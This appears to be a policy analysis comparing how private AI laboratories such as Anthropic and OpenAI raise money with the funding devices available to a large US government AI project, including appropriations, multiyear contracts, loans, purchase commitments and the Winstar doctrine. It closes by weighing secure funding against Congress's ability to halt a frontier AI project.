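The computing power is not certain to arrive either. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on another company getting financing, facilities or approvals. SpaceXAI, which develops rival AI models, can also cancel its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. By the end of May 2027, it could withdraw capacity for which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, before much of the longer-term capacity is ready.

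### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a letter of intent to build data centers using at least 10 gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. NVIDIA (2025) said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", starting in the second half of 2026. Divided evenly, that would have been up to $10 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI and its partners would have had to raise much of the money for each stage before Nvidia paid its share.

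A letter of intent usually does not oblige either side to complete the deal. In early 2026, months before the first gigawatt of computing capacity was due, Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead of making the $100 billion investment outlined in their letter of intent, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

In July 2026 Nvidia was also in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI data center campus in Ohio and to finance $350 billion of chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that the planned guarantee had fallen to under $120 billion by mid-August. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put Nvidia's support for the first phase at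 up to $105 billion. OpenAI has agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts from the site, and the first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028.

Nvidia's original $100 billion investment would have given OpenAI cash. The $105 billion guarantee is not a direct substitute, because it mainly makes it easier for others to lend to OpenAI and costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays its bills.

The original letter between Nvidia and OpenAI resembled an authorization without an appropriation, because Nvidia could change its offer until it signed a binding contract. Intel had to give the US government shares in return for grants even after they had been awarded. Nvidia still had a commercial reason to keep supporting OpenAI, which buys its chips, and the two companies replaced the first arrangement with another within months. The Super Collider, by contrast, had no other source of money large enough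 to continue after the House rejected it.

### What Anthropic could survive

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations between October 2026 and the end of 2030. After the share sale it had about $249 billion, counting the proceeds and the $131 billion it already held but ignoring fees and recent spending. The rest has to come from revenue or new investors.

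Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, it would bring in $68 billion a year, or about $289 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic would then have

$289 billion + $249 billion − $452 billion = $86 billion

for salaries and everything else, or about $20 billion a year. So the company could probably meet its obligations for four years without any growth, though it would have little money left for the other $449 billion due from 2031 to 2045. If revenue fell by half, it would be about $58 billion short by the end of 2030, before paying its staff. It could reduce that gap by canceling the SpaceXAI contracts.

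Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. He said that buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, while buying too little could send customers to its competitors. Federal managers must also guess how much money Congress will provide, but they rarely owe hundreds of billions of dollars if they guess too high.

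### How steady private money has been

Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first three weeks of trading. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They fell below the $83 offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). On November 30 they rose almost 16%, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (2026). By December 4 they traded at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

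Through these swings, Anthropic kept all the money it had raised, because investors who lose confidence can only sell their shares to someone else. The share price matters when the company next needs money. At $120 a share, it could raise the same amount as in November by issuing about 30% fewer shares.

OpenAI has had more trouble. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below the company's internal target, according to Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal. Customers disliked its new GPT-6.2 model, and competitors were gaining business. OpenAI also lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

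OpenAI was trying to raise more money at the time. It lowered its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had found only about $11 billion by November 6, according to Huxiu. This was about eight months after it raised $122 billion, so private laboratories can also have to seek funding roughly every year, as government agencies do. But if this round fails, OpenAI still has the money from earlier rounds and time to cut its spending or try again. An agency that loses its appropriation may have only small balances left from earlier years.

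A bad report about one company can also make it harder for others to raise money. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12% on December 4, the day after the report on OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia's shares fell 8% the same day, although its chief executive's Senate hearing on December 3 may have caused some of that drop.

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, it called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes problems more likely to spread. Google's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing. Google sells computing to Anthropic, has promised to finance it and owns shares in it worth about $189 billion. If Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, Google might lose payments under the computing contract and much of the value of its shares.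 It could also defer the financing tied to Anthropic's revenue targets when Anthropic most needed the money.

Some of the debt is also hard for outsiders to see. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging the loans, and the deal was apparently meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Nobody had publicly confirmed that it had closed.

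### Public and private terms side by side

| | US government project | Private AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Golden Dome got nearly $25 billion in one law | Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and $117.6 billion in November |
| Speed | Usually at least 18 months from planning to money | Less than six months from Anthropic's draft filing to its public sale |
| Timing | Usually a year at a time | Large sums at irregular intervals, and some payments as capacity arrives |
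| Conditions | Limits on purpose, new projects and moving money | Revenue targets, delivery of computing and repayment of loans |
| Who can end it | Either chamber can refuse new money, and the executive can stop many awards | Managers can end it, and investors, lenders or customers can withdraw support |
| Usual danger | An election, a budget dispute or a new priority | Weak sales, a market fall or a better competitor |

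The government can also fund a project quickly when one party controls both chambers of Congress and wants it. Golden Dome got its money about six months after the president ordered it. The gap in the amount of funding is harder to close than the gap in speed. Anthropic expects to incur $70.7 billion of its obligations in a single year, while the Energy Department's entire AI budget for FY2026 was $889 million.

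Private owners also have less power to stop a project than Congress does. At Anthropic, an independent trust can choose most of the board, and the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The shares that suppliers bought in November generally carry no vote. Investors who paid $119.5 billion for shares can sell them, but they can't order Anthropic to stop building a model. This protects a long project from impatient investors, but it also leaves investors with little control if the managers spend badly, as happened at some of China's state-backed chip companies.

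The comparison makes private funding look better than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most successful fundraisers in the industry. A fair sample would include AI companies that ran out of money, just as the public cases include the Super Collider and Constellation. Investors also paid for a share of future profits. They had a reason to expect profits because Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from its models in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. A national laboratory that offered its models free to scientists would have no such growth to show investors, however useful its work was.

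## Which funding devices could give a state AI project secure money

A state AI project would need a very large budget to match the private laboratories. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Berg and Ho (2025) used two historical projects to estimate how large such a project could be. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would take about $122 billion a year, and matching NASA's share at the height of Apollo, around 0.8%, would take $244 billion.

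They estimated that three years of spending at the higher rate could pay for a training run with about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They focused on physical limits such as chips and electricity and assumed "ample investment and political support", which may be the hardest part for a government to obtain.

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion a year today. Its Apollo figure probably differs from Berg and Ho's because they count NASA's entire budget.

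Congress gave the Energy Department $49.1 billion for FY2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and more than half went to the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Even the $122 billion project would cost two and a half times the department's entire budget every year.

Private spending has grown so much since mid-2025 that these sums no longer look exceptional. Berg and Ho expected US spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year, so an Apollo-sized project would have roughly matched the national total. In October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes that as nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

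Some of that money goes to other countries or to things other than AI. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment within the United States at just under $600 billion in 2026, about five times the cost of the Manhattan-sized project. Forecasters expect the big cloud companies' capital spending to reach about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029 (Slok 2026, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*). A government that spent 0.4% of GDP would be one large buyer among several, unless it also took control of private computing, as Berg and Ho's scenario assumes.

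### How yearly risk adds up

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of cancellation at each yearly vote. Its chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − yearly risk)^(number of votes)

which for five votes is 0.9^5, or 59%.

| Yearly risk of cancellation | Chance of surviving 2 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

To have a 90% chance of surviving five yearly votes, the project would need a cancellation risk of about 2% per vote. The Super Collider won four yearly appropriations for construction and lost the fifth.

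Real risks change from year to year. In Lewis's study of federal agencies, the risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from the other party. A project that faces a 10% risk each year has a 59% chance of surviving five years. If the risk rose to 16.7% in the last two years, that chance would fall to 51%. The votes also aren't independent. A project that wins easily one year will probably win the next, so the simple formula may overstate the danger for a popular project.

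A funding device can make a project's money more secure by reducing the number of votes it must win or by making a loss less likely at each one. If Congress provides all the money at the start, opponents have to pass a law to take it back. Suppose they have a 2% chance of doing so in each of the next four years. The project then has a 92% chance of keeping its money, compared with 66% if it had to win four more votes, each with a 10% chance of defeat.

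### What each device costs in the first year's budget

A hypothetical project costing $100 billion over five years would spend $20 billion a year, about a sixth of the Manhattan Project's rate but far more than the $1.2 billion that appropriators refused the Genesis Mission. How much of the $100 billion budget officials count, or "score", at the start varies greatly with the funding device.

| Device | Counted in the first year | Precedent |
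|---|---|---|
| No-year lump sum | $100 billion | The first $19 billion for chip factories in 2022 |
| Advance appropriations | $20 billion | Veterans' hospitals |
| Multiyear contract | $20 billion, and sometimes the cancellation cost | Tomahawk missiles |
| Loans or guarantees | The expected loss, perhaps $10 billion | Energy Department loans |
| Public corporation | Up to $100 billion of borrowing authority | Tennessee Valley Authority |
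| Purchase commitment | $100 billion if it is unconditional | Covid vaccines |
| Shares | The full price of shares bought that year | Intel |

### Voting the money at the start

A no-year lump sum gives the best protection against delay, because a continuing resolution can't hold it at last year's rate and the president can't withhold it until it expires. But Congress has to find room for all of it in one year. The FY2026 spending bill that funds the Energy Department, the Army Corps of Engineers and several smaller agencies totaled $61.7 billion, so the $100 billion would not fit without a much higher spending limit. Congress could use reconciliation instead, although Golden Dome got one large payment that way and could not get a second.

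A later Congress can still rescind any money the agency has not put under contract. The July 2025 reconciliation law rescinded such money from the 2022 climate law, while giving the National Nuclear Security Administration $3.9 billion that it can use through FY2029.

An agency can protect its money by signing contracts quickly, but this is a poor way to buy computer chips. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Spending $100 billion on chips in the first year would therefore buy 100 units of computing, if one unit costs $1 billion at first. Spending $20 billion a year would buy

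20 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3² + 1.3³ + 1.3⁴) = 181 units,

although much of it would arrive later. A project could avoid part of this loss by ordering computing capacity for future years without fixing the chip model, if a supplier would agree.

Advance appropriations suit that buying schedule better. Congress could approve $20 billion now for each of the next five years, and each portion would count against the budget only in the year it became available. Congress already funds veterans' hospitals this way, approving more than $100 billion one year in advance, and they stayed open during the 2025 shutdown.

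However, veterans' health care has support in every district and both parties. Some of the energy money in the 2021 infrastructure law also came through advance appropriations, and Congress redirected billions of the energy money. Later legislators have a particular reason to cancel an advance appropriation, because it leaves less room in their own year's budget for other things.

### Multiyear contracts and the Tomahawk charge

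With a multiyear contract, an agency orders several years of goods at once, but Congress still provides the money each year. If Congress stops funding the contract, the government owes the supplier a cancellation charge for investments it made in expectation of the later orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025), this charge discourages the government from canceling.

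The Pentagon's largest recent example is a $22.9 billion contract with Raytheon for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the U.S. Navy (2026) announced in August. It lasts seven years and covers more than 7,000 new and upgraded missiles, as Fabey (2026) reports in *US Navy awards Raytheon USD22.9 billion Tomahawk-production contract*. Only about $257 million, or 1% of the total, came from the FY2026 budget. The Navy had requested about $3 billion for FY2027 and expected to ask for the rest in later years.

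The Navy planned to buy 785 missiles in FY2027 but requested regular funding for only 58. The other 727 depended on the reconciliation bill that Congress never passed. If the program has no funding by June 2027, the Army and Navy could owe a cancellation charge of up to $4.4 billion, according to the White House list that Rosenberg describes. That is about 17 times the FY2026 money behind the contract.

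The charge has already been useful to the program's supporters, since the White House cited it when asking Congress for an exception in the next continuing resolution. But it doesn't force Congress to pay for the missiles, and ending the contract would still save roughly $18 billion.

Most AI purchases would struggle to qualify for a contract like this. The United States Code's *Multiyear contracts* chapter requires a stable design, a steady need and a fixed price. It limits a contract to five program years, so the Tomahawk deal presumably relies on a special exception. For contracts above $500 million, the Pentagon needs approval in both an appropriations act and another law. A government computing center might get a multiyear contract for cooling equipment, but probably not for chips that change almost every year or for research whose result nobody can specify.

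The chapter also does not cover the Energy Department. A separate law requires civilian agencies that have not fully funded a multiyear contract to set aside the estimated cancellation cost along with the first year's money. Under the Tomahawk terms, the department would have needed another $4.4 billion before it could sign.

Congress has made exceptions for unproven designs. In FY1998 it let the Navy use a single contract for the first four Virginia-class submarines before construction of the first had begun. These contracts, called block buys, can run for more than five years and do not have to meet any standing legal tests. But they are less likely to include a cancellation charge, so suppliers have less reason to invest.

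Multiyear contracts also compete with one another for money. The Pentagon asked for up to $28.8 billion in multiyear munitions contracts for FY2026, according to an explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. Appropriators could add only $8.4 billion to the president's whole defense request. Defense Daily's *Appropriators Fund More Multi-Years For Munitions* reports that they approved contracts for eight munitions, including the Tomahawk, but not everything the Pentagon wanted.

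### Loans, guarantees and a corporation that borrows

Loans need the smallest appropriation. Since a 1990 law, the budget has counted the government's expected loss on a loan or guarantee, and not the amount lent. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of private loans for data centers, expects a fifth of them to default, and expects to recover half the money on those. Ignoring interest and fees, the cost is

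$100 billion × 20% × 50% = $10 billion.

Congress would appropriate $10 billion, and lenders would provide the $100 billion. Once the government has signed a guarantee, a later Congress can't simply withdraw it. A conditional offer is much weaker. In July 2025 the Energy Department canceled one for $4.9 billion that would have supported a long-distance power line.

Tesla repaid a $465 million loan from the department early, in 2013. Solyndra, a solar panel maker, went bankrupt in 2011 with a $535 million guarantee, and opponents of the program cited the failure for years. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. Loans suit projects like this, which have a paying customer, but not a national laboratory that gives scientists free computing, because it has no income to repay a lender.

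A public corporation could borrow for many projects at once. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, has sold bonds since 1959 to build power plants and repaid them from electricity sales. It can owe up to $30 billion, and its power business does not need a yearly appropriation. The federal budget still counts its borrowing and spending.

An AI corporation could not get around the yearly vote so easily. If it borrowed $100 billion at 5% interest and repaid the debt over five years, about the working life of the chips, it would owe

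$100 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05^−5) = $23 billion a year.

A government corporation could sell computing to companies, but it would have to compete with Amazon and Google. If its main customers were federal agencies, they would pay from their yearly appropriations, and a cut to those agencies' budgets would leave the corporation unable to pay its lenders.

A self-financing corporation can run into trouble when demand falls short. TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors and canceled eight in the 1980s, and its customers had to help pay for the unfinished plants. Such a corporation is also still subject to political control. In 2025 President Trump removed enough of TVA's directors to leave the board without a quorum.

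Congress would have to create the corporation, because a 1945 law restricts agencies from setting up corporations on their own. The Commerce Department used this restriction against Natcast, the chip research nonprofit, in 2025.

### Promising to buy, or buying shares

With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product and leaves the supplier to raise the capital. In July 2020, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine that regulators had not yet authorized. Pfizer would receive the money only if it delivered the doses. The government could make this promise because Congress had already provided emergency funds.

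The same method could work for computing, which a contract can specify in chips and hours. But an unconditional promise to buy $20 billion of computing a year for five years would count as $100 billion in the budget at the start. If later payments instead depend on appropriations, only the first year's $20 billion counts at the start, but lenders will worry about the other four years' payments.

Leasing the chips may not help, because federal rules have traditionally treated a lease as a purchase if it covers more than three-quarters of an item's expected life. A four-year lease of chips that last five years would cover 80%, so it would count as a purchase.

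A company that raises money by selling shares does not have to repay it. Intel can therefore spend the government's $8.9 billion, and a later administration that disliked the deal could only sell the shares. The budget normally counts the full purchase price as spending, even though the government can resell the shares.

Buying shares may also give the government little control. Anthropic's public share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so $122 billion would have bought about 8% of it, and the founders would still have controlled most of the votes. The government would do better to buy shares in a small company it wanted to build up, although it would also have to pay for that company's next stage.

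### What one Congress can promise for the next

A later Congress can repeal any law that Congress passes now, but Congress can let an agency sign a contract that will cost money to break. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is the main modern case on this distinction.

Hundreds of savings banks, called thrifts, failed in the 1980s, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. Regulators encouraged healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. In return, the buyers could count the gap between what they paid and what the assets were worth toward their required capital. Congress banned this accounting in 1989. Two of the three thrifts that later sued no longer had enough capital, so regulators seized them.

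The thrifts sought damages rather than asking the Court to block the 1989 law. They argued that the government had taken on the risk of a change in the law when it made the agreements. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government was liable, though for different reasons. Congress could still change the rules for savings banks, but the government had to pay damages for breaking its agreements.

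The main opinion quotes an 18th-century statement of the rule that no parliament can bind its successors. It adds that Congress has some power to bind later ones by creating "vested rights", such as a bondholder's right to repayment, but calls the extent of this power "somewhat obscure". Vermeule and Posner (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that legislatures should be able to bind their successors. They acknowledge that the Court treats the rule against this as a constitutional axiom, so an AI project could not safely depend on their view.

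*Winstar* gives a project limited protection because most federal contracts let the government end them for its own convenience, and many multiyear agreements make later payments depend on appropriations. Officials who use either clause properly do not break the contract. The Antideficiency Act also limits the government's ability to make stronger promises.

Even large damages may not change Congress's mind. The Energy Department signed contracts to collect used fuel from nuclear power plants starting in 1998, but the government has never opened a permanent site to store it. It has since paid the plants' owners more than $10 billion in damages. The money comes from a permanent Treasury fund for court judgments, so appropriators didn't have to cut another program to pay.

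Likewise, if a government cancelled an AI project, a chip supplier might recover its losses years later, but by then the researchers would have lost their computer and probably found other jobs.

### The US-China commission's proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Under the proposal, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, Congress would give the executive "broad multiyear contracting authority" and "associated funding" for leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

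The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, known as DX. Suppliers would then have to fill the government's orders for chips and electrical equipment before anyone else's. The rating could shorten the wait, but the government would still need money to buy the equipment.

Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, criticized the commission for not explaining or defending the idea in its nearly 800-page report. It asked who would lead the project, whether the companies would have to merge, and whether anyone would need data centers costing $100 billion. The doubt about data centers looks weaker two years later, now that Anthropic alone has taken on about $900 billion of obligations, mostly for computing. Congress would still need answers to the other questions before it could write a budget.

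The proposal's strength depends on what the commission meant by "broad" authority, which it didn't specify. If Congress only extended the Pentagon's existing rules to AI, the requirement for a stable design would rule out much of the work. If Congress dropped that requirement, the government could sign longer agreements, but each would still depend on yearly funding.

A stronger version would let officials sign binding contracts before Congress appropriates the cash. Vannevar Bush asked for this power for the Manhattan Project in 1942, and the federal highway program uses a form of it today. Suppliers could rely on the government's promise, and Congress would have little choice but to pay when the bills came due. The budget would count the full amount when Congress granted the authority, so supporters would face much the same fight as they would over a lump sum.

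Chessen and Martell object to the Manhattan model for a different reason. They argue that a secret, highly centralized project would put too much power in a few hands and make the public distrust AI. They prefer an open program like Apollo, with money for safety research, education, energy and practical uses of AI. Their program would have more beneficiaries to defend it in Congress but would also be harder to write into a few large contracts.

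### The case for keeping the yearly vote

Every device that makes money secure also makes a bad project harder to stop. If Congress had signed contracts for the whole Super Collider in 1989, it might have paid for a machine that was no longer worth the price.

The value of being able to stop can be estimated. Suppose that after two years of the $100 billion project, $60 billion remains to be spent, and there is a 30% chance that the project has turned out to be a waste. The option to stop is worth

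30% × $60 billion = $18 billion.

If stopping requires a cancellation charge of 20% of the remaining cost, about the same proportion as for the Tomahawk, Congress saves $48 billion by stopping, and the option to stop is worth $14.4 billion. The charge therefore costs taxpayers $3.6 billion on average. The Congressional Research Service reports that estimates of the savings from multiyear contracts often fall between 5% and 10%, which would be $5 billion to $10 billion for this project. With savings of that size, the contract is a good bargain. But nobody has verified such savings very well, and a Pentagon review of four aircraft programs found only 2% to 8%. If the savings were 2% and the risk of failure were higher, the yearly vote would be better.

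Securing one project's money also shifts cuts onto others. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drones if the reconciliation bill failed. If long contracts had covered those weapons, the Pentagon would have had to pay cancellation charges or cut something else. Locking in more of a budget leaves Congress less able to respond to a war or a new technology.

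Legislators lose influence as well as flexibility. The United States Studies Centre's *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* warns that the administration's funding tactics have kept priorities such as Golden Dome away from regular oversight. It also finds that members of both parties increasingly see a challenge to their control of the budget.

This argument is especially strong for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, because the project could be dangerous as well as wasteful. If its developers found they could not control a model, Congress might need to stop the work at once. Managers with guaranteed funding and suppliers expecting a large order would have reasons to play down the problem.

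Supporters of secure funding can reply that the yearly vote is a poor safeguard because a dangerous training run might begin and end between two appropriations. A CR could make things worse by continuing to fund an AI system that Congress had decided to replace, while blocking a new program to make it safer. A CR kept NASA paying for Constellation in the same way.

The yearly budget process also delays projects that nobody wants to stop, as GAO found at the Pentagon. The annual vote is an ineffective control because it ends good projects by accident and dangerous ones too late.

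Congress could separate the decision to fund the project from the decision to halt training by funding the project for several years and giving an independent body the power to order a halt. Staff and suppliers would still be paid during a halt, so managers would have less to lose by reporting a problem. But the body might need some control over the money to make managers listen, such as the power to delay the next payment. A president who could choose the body's members might then use that power to stop the project for political reasons, much as the White House blocked aid to Ukraine in 2019.
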